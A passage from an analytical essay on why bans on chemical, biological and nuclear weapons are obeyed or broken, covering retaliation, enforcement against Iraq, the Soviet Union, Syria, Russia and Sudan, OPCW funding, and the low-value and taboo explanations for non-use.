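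The evidence against Sudan is currently much weaker than in the other cases. Sincere witnesses can also be wrong about the cause of what they saw. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, relying heavily on refugees' accounts of a "yellow rain". Matthew Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

### One government, two kinds of enemy

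A simple way to test the retaliation hypothesis is to compare how the same government treated different enemies. This holds the government's morals and legal obligations roughly constant.

| Government | Whom it gassed | Whom it did not gas on any scale | What the second enemy could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | Ethiopians, 1935–36 | Britain, 1940–43 | Reply with gas |
| **Japan** | Chinese, from 1937 | United States, 1941–45 | Reply with gas |
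| **Egypt** | Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | Israel, 1967 | Retaliate heavily, perhaps with unconventional weapons |
| **Iraq** | Iranians and Kurds, 1983–88 | US-led coalition, 1991 | Reply with gas or nuclear weapons |
| **Syria** | Rebels and civilians in their areas | Israel | Retaliate heavily, probably with nuclear weapons available |

Iraq did not use its large chemical stocks against the coalition in January and February 1991, even though it was losing badly. American-led investigators later established that in March, days after the ceasefire, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin on Shia rebels in the south, who had no means of retaliating.

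The best-known case of mutual restraint is that of Germany and Britain in the Second World War. Each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but neither used them on the other, even as they firebombed each other's cities. Germany also had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent to which the Allies had no equivalent. German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too, so Germany held back partly for fear of weapons the Allies did not have.

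Moral scruple cannot explain Germany's decision not to use gas in battle, because its government was murdering millions of people with gas in extermination camps. In May 1942 Churchill extended Britain's threat of retaliation to protect an ally, announcing on the radio that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* suggests that this may have saved a great many Soviet soldiers. President Roosevelt made a similar threat on China's behalf that June, but Japanese troops kept using gas there. Historians date Tokyo's order to stop to 1944, when American forces were closing in on Japan.

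In the repeated game, the delay *k* before others notice a gas attack is usually close to zero, so restraint depends almost entirely on *q*, the chance of a response. A government could expect a response from Britain or the United States but hardly any from Ethiopian villagers.

### Where the explanation falls short

Both sides in the First World War had gas from September 1915, and both kept using it for three years even though the other could retaliate. Fear of retaliation can keep a state from starting, but once both sides have started, neither has much left to lose by continuing. The restraint of 1939 to 1945 was therefore more fragile than it looks, because a single large attack could have ended it.

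*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation* (1994), an article by the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro, raises a more serious difficulty. It notes that between the world wars governments had singled out three practices as inhumane: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of non-military targets. All three could invite retaliation, and governments wanted limits on them all when the Second World War began. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed, while the one on gas held. If fear of retaliation were enough to restrain governments, Britain and Germany should also have spared each other's cities.

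Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* attributes the difference to the armed forces' beliefs about how to fight, which shaped what each country wanted to limit. Britain had a force dedicated to bombing, and German naval officers had built their plans around the submarine. No major army had made gas central to its thinking, and many officers saw it as a nuisance that would slow an advance. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) lists Germany's early victories with conventional weapons and its shortage of raw materials as reasons for neglecting gas, but adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

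Two wartime decisions support his doubts that fear of retaliation explains why states held back. In the summer of 1940, Britain planned to spray mustard agent on its own beaches if German troops landed, even though Germany could have retaliated against British cities. In 1945 the United States had an enormous stock of gas and had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan had lost most of its ability to retaliate. American planners considered using gas in attacks on Japanese-held islands, but the United States never did.

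Treaty law alone is no better an explanation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* reports that Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy found leaders sometimes spoke of legal restraint but mostly acted from other motives. World opinion did make Britain and the United States hesitate. The Protocol may also have made the threat of retaliation more effective by setting a limit that both sides recognised, so that each knew what would provoke a reply.

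The comparison in the table is also weakened because countries that can reply with gas can usually protect themselves against it. Britain had issued tens of millions of gas masks by the start of the war. The coalition troops of 1991 had protective suits, and their ground attack lasted only a hundred hours. Ethiopian soldiers had no masks, and many went barefoot over ground that Italian aircraft had sprayed with mustard agent. Italy therefore had more to gain and less to fear from using gas in Ethiopia than it would have had against Britain. The pattern in the table would look much the same if generals cared only about whether gas would work. Civilians who support an insurgency are the least protected victims, and Horschig and Tezcür describe chemical weapons as a "force multiplier" against them.

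### Whom the ban protects

A rival explanation is how outsiders regarded the victims. *A Conditional Norm*, Tezcür and Horschig's study of colonial wars between the world wars and later civil wars in the Middle East, argues that the rule against gas never applied equally. Governments found it easier to justify gassing people whom outsiders considered less than civilised, and other states reacted weakly when they did. Britain's allies expelled dozens of Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, but no investigation followed when Amnesty International alleged in 2016 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in Darfur, though Tezcür and Horschig accept that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence.

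This view and the retaliation hypothesis mostly predict the same victims, because peoples whom Europeans looked down on were also usually poor and badly armed. The predictions differ for the German-Soviet front. Nazi ideology ranked Slavs close to the bottom of humanity, and some three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, most of them from hunger, disease or shooting. If contempt for the victims were enough, gas should have been common on that front, but Germany did not use it there apart from a few reported incidents, such as attacks on Soviet fighters in the quarries near Kerch in 1942. Ukraine also fits the retaliation hypothesis better, because its soldiers have been attacked with CS even though most Western governments sympathize with them.

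Tezcür and Horschig are more convincing about how other states behave. A victim with no gas of its own depends on other states to threaten the attacker, and those states choose whom to protect. Churchill threatened Germany on behalf of the Soviet army because Britain badly needed that army to survive. Nobody made a comparable threat for the Ethiopians or the Kurds.

### The wars without gas

A list of attacks leaves out the far more numerous wars in which nobody used chemical weapons. In 2024 about sixty armed conflicts involved at least one government, and serious allegations of chemical use arose in only a handful of them. Most of those governments were fighting rebels who could not have retaliated with gas. Chemical attacks seem to happen almost only when the enemy cannot retaliate in kind, but that inability is far from enough to bring one about. The chemical treaties may be part of the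 reason, since most governments no longer have a stock that would tempt them. But chlorine is easy to buy, so a lack of stocks cannot fully explain the restraint.

Recent use has also been limited by historical standards. Chemical attacks caused well under 1 per cent of the deaths in Syria's war, and the only agent the OPCW has confirmed at the front in Ukraine is a tear gas. Users nearly always deny using chemical weapons, which the political scientist Price (2013) takes as a sign that the norm still has force. The analyst Luke O'Brien draws a similar conclusion from the limited and secretive use of gas in earlier wars. Horschig and Tezcür reply that secrecy cannot explain why other governments did so little once they knew. Small attacks are ambiguous evidence in any case. An attacker may limit them out of respect for the ban, or because a barrel of chlorine is enough to drive people out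 of a basement but too little to provoke foreign air strikes.

The CWC outlaws retaliation in kind, the threat of which may explain much of the restraint before 1993. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using chemical weapons against its soldiers, but it cannot lawfully respond with chemical weapons, so any punishment has to take another form or come from other states.

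## What happened to the states that broke the bans

Governments can respond to a breach without breaking the bans themselves. They can investigate, name a culprit, refer the case to the United Nations, impose sanctions, suspend the violator's rights in the treaty organisation or use force. Only Syria has faced all of these responses.

| Response | Who decides | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|
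| **Investigation** | The OPCW or the UN Secretary-General | The accused government controls the site |
| **Attribution** | Investigators with a special mandate, or national intelligence agencies | Few investigators have the mandate, and the accused dismiss national findings |
| **Referral** | The OPCW's members, or any party to the BWC | A permanent member can veto action |
| **Sanctions** | The Security Council for all states, otherwise each government for itself | The veto, or the violator's trade with everybody else |
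| **Loss of rights** | The OPCW's members, by two-thirds of those voting | The violator can keep its weapons |
| **Force** | The Security Council, or states acting without it | Nobody has attacked a nuclear power over a breach |

Governments have fought hardest over attribution. Investigators can confirm that a shell contained sarin without accusing anyone, but once they say who fired it, other governments have to act or explain why they won't. The UN inspectors who confirmed the Ghouta attack in 2013 had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By October 2017 the team had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate three times in under a month, and the mandate ended that November.

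In June 2018, the OPCW's members bypassed the veto by voting to create the Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies those responsible for chemical attacks, but only in Syria. For other countries, the decision lets the OPCW help a member investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the culprits. In its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government urged the organisation to go further for Ukraine and attribute the attacks there under its existing mandates.

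The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks without a Security Council vote. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a Russian state media report, describes an appeal in October by Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries for a review of the 1989 rules for these investigations. Rules that old may well need revising, but a review would also give states a chance to weaken one of the few procedures that none of them can veto.

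### Iraq in the 1980s

UN specialists reported in March 1984 that mustard agent and tabun had injured Iranian troops. The Security Council's president responded with a statement that condemned chemical warfare without naming Iraq, and the Council didn't name Iraq until another statement two years later. In May 1988, two months after Halabja, it passed a resolution that condemned the use of gas but called on both sides to refrain from it. On 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire and one day after Iraqi aircraft gassed Kurdish villages, the Council finally promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons in future.

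No country had to veto action against Iraq in the UN Security Council, because the major powers feared an Iranian victory more than they objected to Iraq's use of gas. The Soviet Union and France sold Iraq most of its weapons. The United States publicly condemned Iraq's chemical attacks in March 1984 but restored diplomatic relations with it that November. It also gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions, and in 1988 American officials knew that Iraq would probably use gas in the offensives that this intelligence helped it plan. After Iraq's chemical attacks on the Kurds, the US Senate quickly passed a sanctions bill, but the Reagan administration opposed it and it never became law.

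Iraq used more gas as the war with Iran went on. By 1988 its army was planning major attacks around nerve agents, and it stopped gassing Iranians only because the fighting ended. Iraq lost its chemical arsenal after 1991, when a coalition had driven it out of Kuwait and the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq faced those terms because it had invaded an oil-rich neighbour, and Saddam Hussein would probably have kept the weapons if he had stayed out of Kuwait.

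Courts later punished some of the individuals involved. A Dutch court jailed a businessman in 2005 for selling Iraq the raw materials for mustard agent, and in 2010 Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the attacks on the Kurds. Al-Majid's trial was possible only because the United States had overthrown the government he served. Iraq's attacks also led to the Australia Group's export controls in 1985 and gave the negotiators of the CWC a reason to hurry.

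### The Soviet Union

From 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC, but no government took the Soviet germ programme to the Security Council, where a veto was certain. Russia made the only complaint the Council has received under the BWC in October 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting germ-weapons work in Ukraine and asked for an inquiry. Two members voted for the inquiry, three voted against and ten abstained.

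Western governments could have imposed their own penalties despite the veto, but they did not. In 1990 and 1991 they wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification, arms treaties and the crisis over Kuwait, so they pressed him in private to avoid embarrassing him. After 1991 the United States was paying Russia to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, which made punishment awkward. American law made that aid conditional on Russia's commitment to its arms treaties, and in 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia's commitment to the chemical and biological ones, which stopped new projects. Within months Congress allowed the president to waive the condition, because most of the money went to making nuclear weapons safer and cutting it off hurt the United States as much as Russia.

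In 2020 Washington restricted American exports to the three military laboratories that no Western inspector has entered. They remain closed.

The programme shrank a great deal in the early 1990s, mainly because the Soviet state collapsed and its successor could not pay for it. Western pressure was partly responsible for Yeltsin's admission in 1992. But once other governments knew about the programme, they did so little that the Soviet Union would have had little to lose even if they had found out early.

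### Syria

A threat of force worked on Syria in 2013. President Obama was preparing air strikes in response to the chemical attack on Ghouta when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed because the United States and Russia pressed it to and because it wanted to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026) reports that the Security Council then imposed the plan.

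The threat of an American attack was not overwhelming, since Britain's parliament had voted against joining in and the US Congress looked likely to refuse as well. The threat worked partly because Russia wanted to spare its ally and had the influence to get Assad to sign. But the UN Security Council's resolution left enforcement to a further vote, and Russia used its veto once Syria started breaking its promises. In February 2017, Russia and China blocked sanctions over the chlorine attacks that the joint team had attributed to Assad's forces.

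The United States then acted without the Council. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people in April 2017, it fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the attacking aircraft had flown from. Syrian jets were using the base again within days, and chlorine attacks continued. A year later, after more than 40 people died in a chlorine attack on Douma, American, British and French missiles hit three sites linked to the chemical programme.

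Chemical attacks became rare after that, and the last one the United States publicly attributed to Assad's forces was in May 2019. The strikes may have deterred him, but he had used chlorine mainly to break besieged rebel districts, and by the summer of 2018 he had retaken most of them. Sarin is a better test of deterrence because he still had some. The OPCW has not confirmed a sarin attack after April 2017, which suggests that Assad learned which attacks would bring missile strikes and kept to less deadly ones. If so, force reduced the deadliest attacks but did not enforce the ban.

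The OPCW's own penalties came later and were milder. Its attribution team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and any others it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and that all its obligations stayed in force.

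No member had ever received such a penalty, according to Newsday (2026). The Oman Observer reports that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran voted against. Abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority. If they did, the motion would have failed with 64 per cent (87 of 136).

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and Assad's conduct supports that view. He kept obstructing the inspectors despite the deadline and the suspension, and Syria began to cooperate only when rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

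The Council gave Syria its rights back on 9 July 2026, by consensus. The members had required Syria to complete every measure on the 2020 list first, but 19 of the inspectors' 26 issues were still open, as many as on the day Assad fell. So in November 2025 the members let the Council decide on the basis of progress instead. That decision "does not create any precedent for the future", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The change was sensible, because the new government was uncovering Assad's weapons and a continued suspension would have punished the wrong people. It also means that nobody has yet seen a suspension make the suspended government change course.

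The people behind Assad's programme have mostly escaped punishment. Shortly after Khan Shaykhun, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 271 employees of the research centre that developed the weapons. Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep (2026) found in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?* that the Treasury dropped 266 of the centre's employees from its list in June 2025, without explanation, while easing sanctions to help Syria rebuild. Assad lives in Russia, out of reach of the French magistrates who want to try him. Syrian courts may eventually hear chemical weapons cases. Abdulghany (2026) urges prosecutors in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* not to charge any detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and the evidence for it.

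### Russia and Sudan

Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and again after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020. Five European governments allege that Navalny was later killed with dart-frog toxin. If so, neither round of sanctions prevented it. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Britain and others have also sanctioned Russia's chemical-defence troops, their commanders and a supplier of gas grenades. Russia was already under some of the heaviest sanctions ever placed on a large economy, so these additional ones did it little further harm.

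In December 2024, Ukraine's security service charged Igor Kirillov, the general in command of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical defence troops, with ordering the use of banned chemicals, and killed him with a bomb in Moscow the next day. The number of gas attacks Ukraine reported kept rising through 2025.

One threat may have had some effect. In March 2022 President Biden warned that NATO would respond if Russia used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and nobody has confirmed the use of a nerve agent at the front. But there is no public evidence that Russia planned to use one, so the warning may not have deterred anything.

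OPCW members have kept Russia off the organisation's Executive Council, though FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports 117 votes for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, objected that a bloc of states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats, according to Vesti. If his count is right, the bloc can block any substantive decision, which needs 28 of the 41 votes. Russia itself lost only one vote, on a body where it never had a veto, and it remains a full member of the convention. CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet germ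 programme, sees a sustained effort by Russia to undermine the OPCW. The votes against Russia have so far given it no visible reason to stop.

Sudan lost its seat on the same day. The United States had concluded in April 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons, and then restricted exports and government credit to Sudan, with which it trades very little. In March 2026 it threatened to reconsider Sudan's place on the Council, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan loses OPCW council seat amid chemical weapons allegations* (2026). The vote looks like the result of that threat, but this is not certain. allAfrica reports that Tanzania and Tunisia replaced Sudan and Rwanda, and Rwanda is not accused of using gas. African states also share out their seats among themselves. Sudan will remain on the Council until its term ends in May 2027.

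Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had already used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification that a member has to answer. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Sudan replied. The case has made little progress since, partly because accusers have not shared their evidence. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that her staff had not yet received any detailed information, and asked them to provide it, confidentially if necessary. Since investigators have not established what happened in 2024 and 2025, nobody can tell whether the pressure has changed the army's behaviour.

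### The unpaid American contribution

Unpaid US contributions weakened the OPCW's power to enforce the ban in 2026 more than any violator did. The United States, the organisation's largest contributor, stopped its payments, and Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned in October that this put the search for Syria's remaining weapons at risk. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, reprints a letter from Koblentz and 18 other experts to the US secretary of state that puts the debt at $17 million, about a fifth of a budget the United States had voted for. The organisation's financial advisers had warned in the summer that inspections might have to stop.

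By 23 November, a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million budget for the year was missing. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that Dallafior planned to pause operations in December to take stock, and that the destruction of munitions in Syria might also have to halt. Erath sees general scepticism in Washington about international organisations rather than hostility to the OPCW in particular. A government does not face this difficulty because it can tax its citizens to pay for the police. The OPCW can take away a member's vote, but only once its arrears reach two full years' contributions.

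### Unequal punishment

As a follower of Hobbes would expect, penalties depended much more on the violator's power and friends than on the seriousness of the breach. Iraq went unpunished while the great powers found it useful. The Soviet Union and Russia, with a veto and thousands of nuclear warheads, have faced nothing worse than sanctions and lost elections. Only Syria came under military attack for using gas, though the Soviet programme was far larger than anything Syria had. Russia shielded Syria from any measure that needed a Security Council vote.

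The usual reply is that Syria gave up its 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons within about a year without a world government. One state threatened it, another pressed it, and an agency in The Hague worked with ships from several navies to remove the weapons. Domestic law is also enforced unevenly, but few people conclude that the law against murder is useless. American police solve only a little more than half of murders, and rich defendants hire better lawyers.

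The comparison with murder makes the treaties look stronger than they are. A murderer can't be sure of escaping punishment, but the five permanent members of the Security Council know before they break a treaty that they can veto any action it might take against them. Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign, has the same flaw, because chapter 18 of *Leviathan* says that subjects can never justly punish their sovereign. A world sovereign would reduce the number of powers above the law from five to one, and that one would have no rival to restrain it.

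The Syrian success also fits Hobbes better than the reply implies, because Assad gave up his declared chemical weapons under threat from a far stronger state. It is evidence against the need for a world government, but not against the need for the threat of force. None of the four cases shows outside pressure making a great power stop violating a ban.

A state attacked with nuclear weapons can retaliate with its own, if it has them, or rely on a nuclear-armed ally to do so. Retaliation would not require a mandate to investigate or a two-thirds majority, and the aggressor could not veto it in the Security Council. The chance of a response, *q*, is therefore much higher for the ban on nuclear use than it has been for either of the other bans, although no one knows whether an ally would really risk its own cities. States with neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed ally are not much better off than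 the victims of gas attacks. When American officials feared in 2022 that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, Ukraine's only protection was Washington's warning to Russia of "catastrophic consequences".

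## Low military value or moral taboo as the reason for non-use

Governments that broke the two bans seldom faced serious consequences, yet most governments have never used chemical or biological weapons. Fear of punishment alone cannot explain that. The weapons may have so little military value that cheating gains almost nothing, so in the repeated game T is barely above R. Or governments may think it wrong to use them, so that using them brings a loss (c) even if nobody finds out. If low value is the whole explanation, the treaties restrained almost nobody, because they banned weapons that armies did not want.

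### What soldiers had against gas and germs

Gas drifts with the wind, and when Britain first used chlorine, at Loos in September 1915, some of it blew back over British troops. Masks protect a prepared enemy from much of the effect. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, reject low military value as the reason for non-use, but they accept that gas was easier to defend against than any other new offensive weapon of its time. Gas also slows the army that uses it, because troops advancing over contaminated ground need masks and heavy clothing too.

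Germ weapons have worse drawbacks on a battlefield. People fall ill days after infection, so an army cannot use disease to stop an attack that is under way. The effect depends on the weather and the victims' health, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's side. A commander can hardly plan an offensive around a weapon with such uncertain results, and a government that wants to destroy cities can do it more reliably with nuclear weapons.

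### The American decision of 1969

Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces the American decision to give up germ weapons to April 1969. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review that month because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, which the Vietnam War had already made unpopular. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later investigated Sverdlovsk, sent studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of little use to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and Meselson's former Harvard colleague.

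That October, the National Security Council staff summarised the review in a top-secret paper. It described germ weapons as cheap and very potent but unreliable and hard to control, and found that lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". They would probably add nothing to an all-out nuclear war. They were also too slow for retaliation, because the country would have to notice the attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill.

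The Council met on 18 November. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, estimated that the illness might take two weeks to appear and the reply another two. Laird said that germ weapons did not deter anyone. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the stockpile because agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, but he admitted that the chiefs cared less about germs than about gas. He wanted to keep gas as a deterrent and said that nobody had ever used it first against a country that also had it.

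Nixon announced his decision a week later. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) shows that he treated three kinds of weapon very differently.

| Weapon | Value that officials saw in it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Germ weapons** | No clear use | Give up all use and limit research to defence |
| **Lethal gas** | Deterring or answering a Soviet gas attack | Keep a stockpile, but never use it first |
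| **Tear gas** | Regular use in Vietnam | Keep using it, and declare that the Geneva Protocol does not cover it |

The same officials, facing the same public criticism, accepted less restraint the more useful they found the weapon. This is good evidence for the low-value explanation. Giving up germ weapons also looked easy to reverse. According to Kissinger's notes for the October discussion, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the United States could quickly make such weapons again if it continued research and kept its factory ready.

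Some writers doubt that officials thought germ weapons useless. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that secret American trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that Nixon renounced them to mislead poorer countries into thinking such weapons were not worth the effort. But officials also called germ weapons militarily useless in secret papers, where they had no reason to mislead each other. A weapon can kill a great many people and still add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Such a country would also have good reason to discourage others from acquiring a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons.

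Moral and legal objections still had some influence. The October summary called the political consequences of a full germ-weapons capability "unacceptable", but added that there was no offsetting military advantage. Officials also worried that most nations would regard the first use of incapacitating chemicals as a breach of the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol therefore gave the United States a reason to avoid using gas even though it had not ratified the treaty.

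A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germ agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. The agency had worked on such agents for assassinations, and the generals' objections hardly mattered for that use.

### Rulers who fear their own people

The American review judged how useful germs and gas were to a superpower. They can be more useful to a government fighting for survival at home. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, calls this motive "regime security". In an abstract in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), he criticises other scholars for concentrating on foreign enemies. He argues that authoritarian rulers may also want these weapons because they fear coups, insurgents or domestic rivals, and uses South Africa and Iraq as his cases.

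The usual military objections to gas mostly did not apply against civilians and rebels without masks, which helps explain why Assad used it when stronger armies did not. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that chemical attacks helped make up for his military weakness, and that his government sometimes judged them worth the risk of foreign intervention.

The same motive makes germ weapons less attractive. A ruler fighting in his own cities wants a weapon that works immediately and affects only one district, but an epidemic could spread to his own soldiers and supporters. South Africa's interest in germs and toxins for killing individual opponents fits this pattern, because poisoning one person doesn't require a fast effect or a large area.

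Koblentz warns that policies may fail if they ignore domestic motives. For example, a threat to retaliate against a country's army may not deter a ruler who expects rebels to kill him if he loses.

### The case for a taboo

Richard Price, who studied chemical weapons, and Nina Tannenwald, who studied nuclear ones, are the political scientists best known for the taboo explanation. Both argue that the stigma against these weapons grew out of particular events and could have turned out differently, and neither attributes it to instinct.

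In Price and Tannenwald's account, the ban on gas began almost by accident. In 1899 delegates at The Hague outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas, largely because nobody had developed one and the promise seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies that wanted protective tariffs and army departments that wanted to survive exaggerated what gas could do to cities. Their campaign backfired by frightening people into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on first use, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Each new ban was easier to accept because it seemed only to repeat an old one.

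Price and Tannenwald's main evidence for a growing stigma is how users of gas have defended themselves. In the First World War, Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with shells. An American senator used much the same argument against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. Neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s tried to defend gas as humane. Iraq did not admit to using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule against its use. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a history programme on which Price appeared, suggests that users helped make gas seem abnormal by refusing to admit to gas attacks.

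Denial shows that governments expect others to disapprove, but not that they disapprove themselves, since a government that felt no shame but feared sanctions would lie too. Price argues that a norm can survive violations, depending on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. Writing soon after the Ghouta attack, he pointed out that about 100,000 deaths from other weapons in Syria had not moved any outside country to act, whereas gas had. He also thought the reaction was strengthening the taboo, which now looks too optimistic because most of the chemical attacks in Syria came later. The stigma led to a threat of air strikes but did not keep Assad from using chlorine.

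Price and Tannenwald answer the low-value case better, attributing the armies' neglect of gas before 1939 partly to legal and moral opposition. An army that expects never to get permission to use a weapon will buy little of it and train little with it, so the weapon will not be much use. Low military value can therefore be a result of the taboo as well as an alternative explanation for non-use. This argument works less well for American germ weapons, because the army had developed and tested them for about 25 years before officials decided that they had no clear purpose.

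On this account, the nuclear taboo also developed slowly. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which followed months of firebombing other Japanese cities. The stigma came afterwards, especially once hydrogen bombs made the destruction seem out of all proportion. It then spread to small nuclear weapons, whatever their military use. According to the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them.

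### Asking the public about nuclear weapons

Price and Tannenwald trace the nuclear taboo mainly to the United States, so American opinion is a reasonable place to test it. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of about 750 Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike was expected to kill the same number of civilians. Different groups read different odds of success. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when each option had a 90 per cent chance of working, compared with about 51 per cent when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance.

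Four in five respondents avoided the nuclear option when it had no advantage, and about half still did when it was twice as likely to work. This does not show indifference, but it does not fit a taboo well either. A taboo is a belief that a weapon is wrong whatever the military gain, and most people who hold one should not change their minds because the odds improve.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harsher choice. Several hundred Americans read about an imaginary war in which an invasion of Iran had stalled and pushing on to Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it even when the expected deaths were two million. Another group considered a conventional bombing that would also kill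 100,000 people, and about 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. With the number of deaths held constant, then, making the attack nuclear lowered support by only about 11 percentage points.

Later experiments mostly agree, though the results depend on how researchers present the choice. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) that many people in Britain, France and Israel, like many Americans, would support a nuclear strike that was expected to work better. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that support fell when respondents read vivid details of what a nuclear explosion does to people.

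Survey respondents risk nothing by approving a nuclear strike, and they would not make the decision in a real war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied war games from the Cold War in which officials and experts played governments. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. The surveys and war games suggest that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who thought a nuclear strike would work, but that the people around the president might hesitate for other reasons.

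### Useful, unlikely to bring a reply, and still not used

Low military value and moral taboo predict the same thing in most wars. Their predictions differ only when a weapon would have been useful and the enemy could not have replied in kind. If governments still held back in such cases, neither low value nor fear of retaliation can be the reason. Price and Tannenwald list cases, some of which are better evidence than others.

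| Case | Why it suggests a taboo | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas in the Pacific, 1944–45** | Japanese troops were dug into caves and could hardly reply | The United States was already winning |
| **Gas in Algeria, 1954–62** | Rebels hid in caves and had no gas | The historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented that French units did use toxic gas there |
| **Lethal gas in Vietnam** | The enemy used tunnels and had no gas | Tear gas did part of the same job |
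| **Nuclear weapons in Korea, 1950–53** | The United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union | Bombs were scarce, allies objected and the military effect was doubtful |
| **Nuclear weapons in Iraq, 1991** | Iraq had no nuclear weapons | The United States did not need them to win |

The Pacific war is the best evidence for a taboo. Mauroni describes President Roosevelt as adamantly opposed to using chemical weapons except as a deterrent, even while his government built up an enormous stock. Roosevelt did not oppose gas because he thought it would fail. But he died in April 1945, and the war ended before his successor had to decide whether to use gas in an invasion of Japan.

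The Gulf War is weaker evidence of a moral taboo than it looks. Price and Tannenwald write that a small nuclear weapon could have been effective in the desert. But Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American officer, recalled in his memoirs that he had studied the option and found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of such weapons.

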